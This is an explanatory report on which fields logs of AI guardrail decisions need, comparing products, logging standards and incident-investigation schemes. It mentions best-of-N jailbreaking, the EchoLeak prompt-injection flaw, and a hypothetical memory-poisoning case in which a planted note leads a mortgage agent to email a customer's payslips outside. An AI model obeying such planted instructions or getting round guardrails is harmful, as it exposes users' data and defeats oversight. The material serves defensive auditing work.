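# What records of blocked and flagged AI requests should contain

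## What is a guardrail record, and who uses it later?

Companies that offer AI models to the public or to other businesses usually place automatic checks, commonly called guardrails, around the model. A guardrail sits outside the main model and may be a fixed rule, a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) or a second language model that judges the text. It inspects a user's request, the model's answer or an action the model proposes to take, and then allows, blocks, alters or flags it. A guardrail record is the stored entry for one such decision. It describes when the decision happened, which check ran, what the check found and what the service did next.

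Nobody reads most of these records. They become important after something has gone wrong, often months later, when someone who was not there reads them and has little other evidence.

### One request and the records it can leave

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that offers its customers a mortgage assistant. The assistant explains products, estimates what a customer can afford and looks up current rates in the bank's catalogue. Guardrails block clearly inappropriate content. Suppose a customer types in her income and debts and asks which mortgage she should take.

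The input check runs before her message reaches the main model, and the service can write its first record at this point. Brown (2026), in *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the database company ClickHouse, gives a sample entry with the time, an identifier that links the entry to the rest of the request, the name of the check, the stage at which it ran, the verdict, a confidence value, the delay in milliseconds, and the versions of the model and the application.

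The main model then reads the message. It may decline to answer, which is called a model refusal, and the service can record that too, although no guardrail has acted. In this case the model needs the current rates, so it proposes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform run guardrails at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool call check inspects the proposed action and the data about to be sent, which might include the customer's income. The tool response check inspects what comes back, because outside content can contain hidden instructions to the model. The output check inspects the finished answer. Finally, the service can record the reply the customer actually received, so one question can leave six entries.

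Many services write fewer records. In an example from Microsoft, an agent (a model that acts through tools) has a guardrail that scans for violent content in the user's messages and the final output, but not in tool calls. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the one on its underlying model, so nothing scans those calls for violence. As *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) argues, a control checks and records only the actions that pass through it.

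What the record contains also depends on who runs the check. Redpanda sells a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and the models they call. When the gateway itself evaluates a guardrail, the customer's audit log records the guardrail's name and result. When Amazon's Bedrock service enforces the guardrail inside the model call, the log does not attribute the block to the guardrail, and Redpanda directs customers to the transcript instead. A check can also run without being logged. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* presents the logging of screening results as a setting that the customer chooses.

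### Seven outcomes that are easy to confuse

A request can end in at least seven ways, and a useful record keeps them apart.

| Outcome | What happened | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The check ran and found no reason to act | A normal answer |
| Blocked | A guardrail stopped the request, the answer or the action | A notice, an error or an empty reply |
| Altered | A guardrail removed or masked part of the text and let the rest continue | An answer, with or based on edited text |
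| Flagged but answered | A guardrail marked the request for attention and let it through | A normal answer |
| Would have been blocked | A guardrail in trial mode reached a verdict of "block" without enforcing it | A normal answer |
| Model refusal | The main model declined; no guardrail stopped the request | A refusal |
| System error | The check failed or never ran | A block or an unscreened answer, depending on the settings |

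Products use the same terms differently. TrueFoundry, another gateway company, uses "flagged" on its dashboard for requests that a guardrail blocked, whereas elsewhere a flag often means only that a request was marked. TrueFoundry labels trial mode separately, which keeps tests of a new rule out of the count of real blocks. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* contains a sample record from its own trial mode in which violence was "detected" and the action was "none". That request would be included in a count of detections but not in a count of actions. Google's project-wide screening raises the same problem because it only inspects by default, and customers have to change the setting to turn on blocking.

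Blocks and model refusals are harder to separate. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, the customer's software receives a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The main model's own refusals carry the same reason, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A second field names the policy area of the classifier that acted, but it can be empty. Someone who counts refusals alone cannot tell whether to adjust the classifier or the model. OpenAI instead returns an error code when it has suspended access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. A monitor that counts errors would therefore miss Anthropic's blocks and count OpenAI's together with network faults.

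Newer services also produce outcomes that don't fit neatly into any of the seven rows. OpenAI may hold a request for additional safety checks and offer the user a faster, possibly less capable model in the meantime. Anthropic lets customers automatically send a blocked request to a second model, so the user can still get an answer after a classifier blocks the request. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics recorded under the model the customer requested will be wrong whenever the second model replies. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so refusals can rise during busy periods even when people are asking for the same things.

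System errors distort the figures most, because the same fault can be recorded as either a blocked or an allowed request. TrueFoundry lets a customer choose whether the gateway blocks requests or lets them through when the guardrail itself fails, so an outage can look like either a surge in abuse or a period with little abuse. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor, Google's own screening service, is unreachable, unavailable in the region or has an internal error. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, points out that an answer with no block signal therefore does not prove that screening ran. A record should use "allowed" only when a check ran and found nothing, because using the same word for unchecked requests is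 worse than leaving the entry blank.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Many classifiers return a score and leave the decision to a rule. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that gives each safety check a score between 0 and 1 and leaves any action to the customer. The threshold is the score at which a guardrail acts. *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, from the gateway software company Kong, shows a block message that includes both a severity score of 4 for violence and the threshold of 2. From these two numbers, a reader can see how far the request exceeded the threshold.

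In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 requests on Monday, and 20 of them break its policy. The guardrail blocks every request that scores 0.80 or more, which catches 15 of the 20 violations. The other five score lower and go through; these are missed violations (false negatives). The guardrail also blocks ten harmless requests, which are false alarms (false positives). On Tuesday the operator lowers the threshold to 0.60, and the same 1,000 requests arrive again.

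| | Monday, threshold 0.80 | Tuesday, threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 25 | 50 |
| Violations among them | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms | 10 | 32 |
| Missed violations | 5 | 2 |

Each record should also carry a policy version, an identifier for the exact rules, thresholds and settings in force at the time. Without it, a policy change that doubles the number of blocks looks like a wave of attacks on a chart, even if users have done nothing different. It also shows why the service answered a request with a score of 0.72 on Monday and blocked the same request on Tuesday.

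If the operator keeps only the 25 requests blocked on Monday, reviewers can work out that 15 of the blocks, or 60%, were right. But the guardrail also missed five violations, a quarter of the total, and reviewers can't find them because they are among the 975 allowed requests that the operator did not keep. To estimate the share of violations missed, people need to review a sample of allowed requests.

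### The people who come back to the record

Engineers are the first to use the record, usually to find out why a response got through. In a hypothetical example from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's loan officer passes on a complaint months after launch that the AI assistant had recommended a mortgage the bank's underwriters later judged unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running at the time, which instructions and settings were active, which customers had access, and who had approved all of this. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

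A safety team uses guardrail records to check whether one person is repeatedly trying to get past a guardrail. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Any single attempt may look unremarkable, so the team has to compare the attempts to see the pattern.

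Business customers who offer a provider's AI to their own users want to know whether a guardrail is stopping legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity and life-science work can set off its classifiers. The record's category field also determines whether the customer pays for a request that a classifier stops before any output. Anthropic charges for these requests in three categories where it measures few false alarms, including biology, but not in cybersecurity.

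Regulators want to establish whether a system stayed within its intended purpose and the law, and Ojewale and colleagues interpret the logging duty for high-risk systems in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act as serving that purpose. Courts ask who knew what, when, and who decided, as in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, where OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before a mass shooting. Ojewale and colleagues caution that, for both regulators and courts, an audit trail (a time-ordered set of records that someone else can check) establishes what happened and in what order, but cannot by itself show that one event caused another. Outside evaluators want to know whether the operator's own figures are true. They need a count of everything the guardrail checked, including what it allowed, but external auditors have typically had little access to internal logs.

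These people have conflicting needs, and the first conflict is over content. An engineer who wants to understand a wrong verdict needs the text that produced it, which may include a customer's salary or a patient's diagnosis. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* describes one compromise, in which the log for one of its guardrails includes the text of a blocked prompt only if the operator has turned that on. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints of the text and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. This protects the customer, but nobody can tell from a fingerprint why a classifier misjudged a sentence.

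The people who use guardrail records also differ over how much the records should reveal about who sent a request. A safety team needs to see that forty requests came from one person, while a business may prefer not to tell its AI provider anything about its users. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, if a business sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the business sends none, the whole organisation may lose access. A gateway can also try to record identity and fail, in which case Kong's log shows "unknown".

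Retention periods vary. Some businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some eligible organisations, saying that it cannot otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for flagged conversations and seven years for the classifier's scores. A court examining a record in its fifth year could therefore find the score but not the conversation it was based on.

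### The requests that nobody stopped

The most serious failures generally come from requests that the guardrail allowed. The bank's guardrails were meant to block clearly inappropriate content, so a log of blocks would very likely omit a polite recommendation of the wrong mortgage. Ojewale and colleagues' second case is harder. A hospital system uses an assistant to draft notes after patients' visits, and staff later notice a cluster of delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results. Each visit may have looked fine on its own, so the investigators need to know which version of the assistant was running during a large number of ordinary visits, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts with hardly an edit.

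False alarms tend to produce complaints, but a person who gets an answer that should have been blocked has no reason to report it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 398,000 appeals against account bans and 42,000 overturned decisions. A ban is a much heavier measure than a single blocked request, but the appeals show how readily people object when a service shuts them out.

Retention rules can make the imbalance worse. Anthropic automatically deletes the prompts and answers it holds under its 30-day rule, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. This is a reasonable way to limit how much private conversation a company stores, but it also means that flagged text is the most likely to be kept, while a violation that every check missed is deleted along with the harmless traffic. The bank's customer complained months after the assistant went live.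 If the bank had kept only what its guardrails caught, or had deleted the rest after 30 days, the engineer who opened her case might not have found the conversation.

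## What do logging standards and current products already record?

Security teams faced the bank engineer's problem long before language models existed, and logging standards exist largely to help them. An operator that follows these standards will have a sound basis for its guardrail records, but must add most of the information that explains a classifier's decision.

### The six items every audit record needs

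*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of safeguards, or controls, for computer systems. Control AU-3 requires every audit record to establish six things. The table applies them to the request with a score of 0.72 that the hypothetical service answered on Monday and blocked on Tuesday.

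| What AU-3 requires | Tuesday's record (invented) |
|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | Guardrail check on a user's message |
| When it occurred | Tuesday, 14:02:07 UTC |
| Where it occurred | Input stage, server 12 |
| Source of the event | The service's mobile app |
| Outcome | Blocked |
| Identity of the people or things involved | User 4471, harmful-content guardrail |

This record satisfies AU-3, but an engineer reading it can't tell that the operator lowered the threshold overnight, or that the request would have gone through a day earlier.

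NIST suggests recording an event's outcome with success or failure indicators, which work well for a login. When a guardrail blocks a message, however, the check has succeeded but the user's request has failed, so two engineers could fill in the same field in opposite ways. NIST also allows results specific to the event, and an operator should use these to record "blocked", "altered" or "check failed".

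An optional extension of AU-3 lets organisations add details such as the access rules that a request invoked. A guardrail rule's identifier would fit there. NIST advises organisations to consider adding only what an audit explicitly needs, because extra details can mislead readers, bury important entries and expose people's private information. Another extension limits the personal information in records to items the organisation identified in a privacy risk assessment.

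Under AU-2, the organisation chooses which events to log and must explain why its choice is adequate for investigating incidents. NIST gives the example of a system that can log every file access but does so only in particular circumstances, because constant logging might slow it down. AI services similarly choose whether to log allowed requests. An operator that logs only blocked requests would have to explain, under AU-2, how it would investigate an answer that it should have blocked.

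### Clocks, tampering and failed logs

One question to the mortgage assistant can leave six entries on several machines, and the investigator has to put them in order. AU-8 requires time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a known offset from it, and lets the organisation choose the precision. An extension of AU-12 also has the organisation combine entries from different components into one trail, with a stated tolerance for differences between clocks. If the gateway's clock runs two seconds ahead of the model server's, a check that ran immediately after an answer can appear to have run two seconds later, and if the gateway's clock runs behind, a late check can appear to have run on time.

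AU-9 requires organisations to protect logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. Its optional extensions include storing the log on a separate system, using media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. NIST is partly concerned that people with high-level access may alter the records when they are the subject of an audit. The engineer who lowered the threshold on Monday night should therefore not be able to edit Tuesday's log.

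Standards disagree about what to do when logging fails. Under AU-5, the organisation must alert staff and decide on any further action, which can include shutting the system down. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends that a logging failure not stop the application. The sample code in *Complete Audit Trail*, a guide to ai-tool-guard, an open-source guardrail for agents' tool calls, also lets the program continue, printing an error if the logger cannot write an entry.

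For a mortgage assistant, it is probably better to keep the service running when logging fails. But a guardrail can then make decisions for hours without any of them being logged, and someone who later reads the log may think there was little activity during that time. Operators that make this choice should at least count the failed writes and alert someone, as AU-5 requires.

### General advice on what to log

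NIST also has a separate guide to managing logs, Special Publication 800-92 (2006). *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) is a draft of its replacement. The draft helps an organisation list its sources of logs, decide what it wants from them and plan how to close the gaps. It deliberately avoids recommendations on the details of log management, so it does not list fields to record. In a note to reviewers, NIST asked whether the guide should address new technologies, including generative AI. The comment period ended in November 2023. NIST was still working through the comments, according to its project page *Log Management* (2021), last updated in November 2025.

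OWASP's more specific advice is to record "when, where, who and what" in every entry and to link all the entries from one user action with an interaction identifier. That identifier would let the engineer collect the mortgage assistant's six entries without guessing from the times. OWASP also suggests recording when the event happened separately from when the system logged it. In ai-tool-guard's sample log, these two times differ by a fifth to a third of a second.

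OWASP's optional items come closer to a guardrail record than anything in AU-3. They include the reason for a result, the response the user saw, the body of the request, and the system's confidence in what it detected, as a word or a number. An operator could follow the required part of the list without recording any of these.

OWASP also warns against leaving out events from "known" users such as security testers, and suggests labelling those events instead. Otherwise, a company that tests its guardrail with hundreds of harmful prompts would either lose the evidence of the test or mistake the test for an attack. OWASP further advises that nobody should be able to switch application logging off completely, and that changes to the level of logging should go through a controlled process.

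The advice on what to leave out is harder to apply. OWASP says logs should not usually contain passwords, access tokens, health information, government identifiers or payment card data in readable form. A conventional application can skip the form field that holds a card number, but people writing to an AI service put such details in the middle of a sentence, and that sentence may be the one the guardrail misclassified.

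### Standards written for AI

OWASP has since published the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable requirements for AI systems at three levels of assurance. Chapter 12 of version 1.0 covers monitoring and logging. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)* is a partly Japanese edition of an earlier draft of that chapter. At the lowest level, meant for every AI application, the draft requires logs to include the time, user, session, model version, a fingerprint of the input, the version of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), a confidence score and the safety filter's decisions. The second level also requires enough detail about filtering decisions for people to audit and debug them.

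This list suits a guardrail much better than the general ones. It includes the score and the model version, but not the threshold or the version of the guardrail's own policy. The draft's treatment of text is more doubtful. By default, it keeps prompts and answers out of the log. Its second level allows their full text only after a security-relevant event, such as a triggered filter, or where the user has consented and there is a documented legal basis. This protects ordinary conversations, but because most missed violations trigger no filter, the operator would have only a fingerprint and a score for them, without the text.

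OWASP's publications differ on this point. *Input threats*, part of OWASP's guidance on attacks against AI, says that logs may include the content of inputs and outputs, subject to legal, privacy and technical constraints. Its list of log contents also includes the detection signals that a request triggered and any filtering or blocking that followed.

The formal international standard for logging in AI systems is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The German standards institute's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the German version as a final draft, so European adoption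 appears to be unfinished.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, describes the earlier draft clause by clause. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight all trigger logging. The log should include error codes, their severity and impact, the part of the system involved, time stamps and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. It should also show how the system handled an error, including retries, fallbacks, notices to the user and recovery. The draft does not impose a fixed data structure, but an annex provides a sample that companies can adapt.

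Much of this suits a guardrail that breaks down. If Google's screening service is unreachable and a request continues unchecked, a log built on this draft should show the failed operation and the fallback. But when a working classifier gives a dangerous request a score of 0.30 and lets it through, no component has failed and there is no error code to log. The draft's routine-operation trigger could still produce a record, but VDE's summary does not mention scores, thresholds or verdicts among the information to log.

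According to Smith, the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on the technical foundation of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and maps it to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). In June 2026 the draft was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on it. It distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in its performance or data, from changes in its users or surroundings. Investigators have to make the same distinction when blocks suddenly rise.

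Engineers also need different tools to use the same field names. The draft OWASP chapter calls for a shared format that covers at least the model, the provider, the type of operation and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs, has conventions for generative AI that name such fields. They describe the call to the model, but a guardrail's developer still has to decide how to describe the guardrail's verdict.

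### What current products write down

The next table compares documented fields from AWS's Bedrock guardrails, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, two gateways (Kong and Redpanda) and ai-tool-guard. The Microsoft entries are fields it advises customers to log in their own applications, not direct output from Azure's filter.

| Field | Cloud services | Gateways and open-source tools |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | AWS: detection and action in separate fields. Microsoft: pass, fail or unknown | Redpanda: denied or masked. ai-tool-guard: allow, deny or require approval |
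| What triggered it | AWS: a category, such as violence | Redpanda: the guardrail's name. ai-tool-guard: the matching rules and a written reason |
| Score | AWS: 0 to 1, from its separate checks service | Kong: a severity score |
| Threshold | AWS: left to the customer when using the checks service | Kong: shown in the block message |
| Text | Microsoft: a fingerprint and the first 80 characters | Kong: the blocked prompt, if the operator turns this on |
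| User | Microsoft: user, session and network address | Kong: the user, or "unknown". ai-tool-guard: details supplied by the application |
| Trial mode | AWS: violence "detected", action "none" | Redpanda: results of a "detect" setting. ai-tool-guard: a yes-or-no field |

The products record little in common beyond the decision, and they use different words for it. Before comparing blocks, a company that uses three of them would have to translate "denied", "fail" and "deny" into one term and check whether each covers the same events.

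The open-source tool, ai-tool-guard, has the clearest record of the five. It records every decision, including decisions to allow a call, along with the rules that produced it. In its sample log, an agent tries to run a tool that deletes everything, and the recorded reason is "Bulk purge is never permitted through the AI assistant." The record type has no score or threshold, which makes sense for a tool that mostly applies fixed rules. It has a risk level, but in the sample the developer assigns it to each tool in advance, so it doesn't measure how suspicious a particular request was.

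The sample log also has no policy version. It identifies the rule behind the blocked deletion as "deny-1". If a developer later rewrites that rule but keeps the identifier, two records can name the same rule but refer to different instructions. ClickHouse's sample entry includes the model and application versions, which would help only if the operator updated the application version with every threshold change.

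Microsoft advises developers to log a fingerprint of the prompt, so that they can recognise repeated malicious prompts without storing personal information. It also advises them to log a cleaned-up sample of the first 80 characters for security investigations. Eighty characters is roughly one short sentence, so the sample can easily miss the harmful part of a long message.

The status code that an application receives is a poor substitute for any of these fields. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, if a person in a chat window triggers the guardrail, the blocked message arrives as though the model had written it. If an agent triggers it, the agent normally receives an error with the code "guardrail_intervened", and its software records the turn as failed. Streaming is an exception because the gateway cannot turn a reply into an error once it has started sending it. A general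 web log would therefore record some blocks as successes and others as errors, depending on who made the request and when the guardrail acted.

Masking is just as inconsistent at Redpanda, where it depends on the model provider. Suppose the bank sets a guardrail to hide account numbers in customers' messages. With Amazon's Bedrock as the provider, the masked message goes on to the model. With other providers, the gateway stops the request and returns the notice for blocked input. An investigator who knew only that the policy was set to mask could not tell whether the message had reached the model.

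Both Redpanda and ai-tool-guard attach guardrail activity to OpenTelemetry traces, so an engineer can see a decision beside the surrounding model and tool calls. ai-tool-guard automatically creates a trace entry with the tool's name, but attaching the decision's identifier requires additional code, shown in its guide.

### Who changed the settings, and who approved it

Even a complete record of one decision doesn't show why the operator chose a threshold of 0.60. Ojewale and colleagues address this by recording human decisions in the same audit trail as technical events. The trail covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of a model and its training data to deployment, monitoring and incidents.

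They propose three types of entry for human decisions. An approval records that someone authorised a step, such as releasing a model to more customers. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or within a limited scope. An attestation states that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasoning, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

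A waiver entry would be especially useful for guardrails. Suppose a hospital complains that a violence filter keeps blocking notes about injured patients, and the operator turns the filter off for that hospital for 30 days. Without a waiver entry, an investigator who finds violent text in the hospital's traffic may think the filter missed it. The entry would show that the operator had turned the filter off, who agreed to it and when it should have come back on.

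Configuration changes are recorded in their own entry, ServingConfigChanged, which covers details such as instructions to the model, text generation settings and connections to other tools. Ojewale and colleagues also want operators to version their safety policies and record which guardrails were active in a deployment. In the hypothetical service, the trail would contain a configuration change late on Monday and an approval for the lower threshold. An engineer who saw blocks double on Tuesday could find the cause in minutes if Tuesday's guardrail records carried the same policy version as the change.

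All entries share a few fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. Everything else goes into a free-form details field. Companies in particular industries can add their own requirements, such as approval before any deployment. A guardrail's score and threshold would have to go in the details field unless an industry required them, so two companies could both adopt the scheme and still produce guardrail records that can't be compared.

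The trail also lets auditors detect changes to old entries. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches its contents, and an auditor who recalculates the chain can find the first mismatch. This works well against careless or partial edits, but someone with full control of the log could edit an entry and recalculate its fingerprint and every later one, or remove the most recent entries, and the chain would still look correct. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside time-stamping services for stronger protection.

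They built a small open-source version to show that companies could add such a trail to existing software with few changes. For live traffic, it records fingerprints of requests and responses, the delay and an optional short preview. Their evidence that it would help investigators comes from the imaginary bank and hospital, so it is unclear how much time it would save in a real investigation, or whether busy staff would write useful reasons for their approvals.

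### The fields a general security log lacks

A log of a guardrail decision that meets only the basic requirements of NIST and OWASP lacks the score, threshold, policy version, text examined and reason. OWASP's optional items could supply a confidence value, the text and a reason, and NIST's optional additions could supply the rule. Neither list includes a threshold or a policy version.

The gap exists because these lists were written for decisions such as logins, where the password either matches or does not, and an investigator rarely needs to know how close it was. To understand a classifier's decision, the investigator has to compare the score with that day's threshold, and also needs the policy version in case the operator had turned off a category or replaced the classifier.

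An engineer who suspects that a verdict on an AI request is wrong has to read the text that was judged. A login record, by contrast, is useful without the password, because the account name and the result explain what happened.

The reason is the least reliable of the five. When ai-tool-guard blocks a deletion, it copies the reason from the rule that matched, so the explanation is necessarily accurate. A classifier may return only a category, such as violence. If a second language model acts as the guardrail and writes a sentence to justify its verdict, that sentence is also generated text and may not describe what led to the block. An operator that stores such explanations should label them as model-generated and keep them in a separate field from the rule or score that triggered the action.

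## Which fields let investigators reconstruct a failure?

Investigators can judge whether a guardrail record needs a threshold or a policy version by removing that field and trying to explain a failure without it.

### A harmful request that scored 0.71

Suppose an AI service blocks any message that its harmful-content classifier scores at 0.70 or more. Nurses complain that it keeps blocking ordinary questions about overdoses, so on Wednesday afternoon the operator raises the threshold to 0.75. On Thursday morning a user asks for help poisoning a relative. The message scores 0.71, so the service allows it and the main model answers. A month later the police ask what happened, and an engineer finds this record.

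| Field | Thursday's record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-58213 |
| Time | Thursday, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Stage | User's message, before the main model |
| Guardrail | Harmful-content classifier |
| Classifier version | 3.2 |
| Raw score | 0.71 |
| Threshold | 0.75 |
| Policy version | 48 |
| Verdict | Allowed |
| Text examined | Stored separately, with restricted access |
| Final outcome | Main model answered |

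The engineer can explain the failure in a few minutes. The score was 0.04 below the threshold, so the guardrail worked as configured. The operator's change log shows that policy version 48 replaced version 47 on Wednesday, and it records who approved the change and why. Version 47 had a threshold of 0.70 and used the same classifier, so the service would almost certainly have blocked this message on Tuesday. Some doubt remains because, although an ordinary classifier nearly always gives the same text the same score, a language model acting as a judge may not.

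### Removing one field at a time

Each row of the next table starts from the full record and removes a single field.

| Field removed | Explanations the engineer can no longer tell apart |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The operator raised the threshold for everyone, made an exception for this customer, or left one server on the wrong settings |
| Threshold | The score was too low for a block, or it was high enough and the service failed to enforce the block |
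| Classifier version | The higher threshold let the message through, or a new classifier gave it a lower score than the old one would have |
| Raw score | The classifier nearly caught the message, or it found almost nothing wrong |

The missing threshold is the most misleading omission. An engineer who remembers the old value of 0.70 would see a score of 0.71 beside the verdict "allowed" and start looking for a software fault that doesn't exist. Investigators may be able to look up the threshold under policy version 48, provided the operator has kept every old version and no customer has a separate setting. Storing the threshold with each decision is safer because it shows the value the guardrail used, which can differ from the official one if an update never reached a server.

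The engineer needs the raw score to choose a repair. If the message scored 0.71, restoring the old threshold would have stopped it but also blocked more nurses. If it scored 0.12, no usable threshold would have stopped it, and the operator would need a better classifier. Rounding the score can be as bad as leaving it out, because a stored score of 0.7 could stand for anything from 0.65 to just under 0.75, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the old threshold would have caught the message.

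The classifier version needs its own field because many operators rent their classifier from another company, which may update it even when the operator's policy stays the same. If an update had arrived the same week, the old classifier might have scored the message 0.78, high enough to block it even at the new threshold. The person who approved Wednesday's change could then take the blame for the supplier's update.

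If a record lacks the policy version, the engineer can sometimes infer it by comparing the time of the request with the time of the policy change. This doesn't work during a gradual rollout, when some servers use version 47 and others use version 48.

### Three kinds of cause

The full record shows why the guardrail let the message through, but not why the main model answered it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to organise the wider search for causes, sorting them into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The approach borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a crew member's error back to the organisation's practices.

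System factors, such as Wednesday's new threshold, come from how developers built the system and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users, tools and filters.

Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that usually looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when the order service limits how many requests it accepts.

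Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. It may miss an input, misinterpret it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or build its own card form when a safer one is available. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

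They then match each kind of cause to the information an investigator needs, and separate what belongs in the incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The table summarizes both.

| Information | Causes it helps identify | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
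| User's prompts and outside information, such as web pages | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full text |
| Logs from the scaffolding, including guardrail results | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full logs |
| The model's reasoning, answers and actions | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full logs |
| Times, identifiers and location | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full details, with anonymised user and session identifiers |
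| System documentation and change logs | System | Links to public documents | Training data and methods, components, test results and changes |
| System artifacts, such as scaffolding code | System | Not included | Secure access in serious cases |
| Settings, such as the exact version and the degree of randomness | All three, but mainly for replay | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Full settings |
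| Access to the model itself | All three, but mainly for replay | Not included | Secure access in serious cases |
| A tool's identity, version, functions and access requirements | Contextual | Basic description | Instructions given to the agent and how it gained access |
| A tool's state, errors and stored information about the user | Contextual | Description of what the tool collects | Calls, responses, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

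For Thursday's failure, the report would include the system version and perhaps a redacted message, while the operator kept the full text. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They would keep logs longer where harm is more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

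Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep a change log for each new model version, but Wednesday's operator raised a threshold without releasing a new model. A company could follow their advice literally and have no entry for the change that caused the failure. Their list includes guardrail outputs but doesn't mention thresholds.

EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft later fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Working only from public documents, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the model's reasoning, activity logs and the change history of Microsoft's defences to examine this. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect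 how it reached its answer, so even the full logs might not settle the question.

### What agents add to the record

An agent can take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators need to know when someone attacks an agent. Two lead authors drew up the list with input from 23 experts in universities and industry.

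Suppose the bank from earlier lets its mortgage assistant fill in applications and email documents. On Monday the assistant reads a stranger's file and saves a false instruction from the file as a note. On Friday, while working for a different customer, it reads the note and emails that customer's payslips to an outside address. A guardrail checking Friday's email might give it a low risk score, because sending payslips is a normal part of applying for a mortgage.

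To trace Friday's failure back to Monday, an investigator needs the whole sequence of messages, reasoning and actions, and a record of what the agent read from memory and wrote to it. Pustozerova and colleagues added the memory record, which Ezell and colleagues do not ask for, to help investigators identify tampering. They also recommend recording the source and version of each piece of outside data, and storing the content itself if nobody keeps versions or if the agent can edit the data.

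The investigator also needs to know whose authority the assistant used. It might have sent the email with the customer's permissions, a bank employee's, or its own, and another agent might have given it the task. Pustozerova and colleagues would record the identity behind each tool call and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the work.

Their list separates what the designers allowed from what happened. An agent may have access to twenty tools and use two, so the log should contain both the available tools and the calls the agent made, with the data it sent and received. The log should also record how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had in practice. The bank's design might require an employee to approve every email, but a busy branch might have switched on automatic approval. An investigator who had only the design document would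 then look for the employee who approved the email, when no employee had.

Logs also need to describe actions in terms an investigator can use. If an agent works through a web browser, a log may show only that it clicked on a certain part of the screen, but the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

These are expert proposals, and neither team tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra fields than without them. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident operators should log. They also point out that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could plan around it.

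### Testing the lists on the Hugging Face attack

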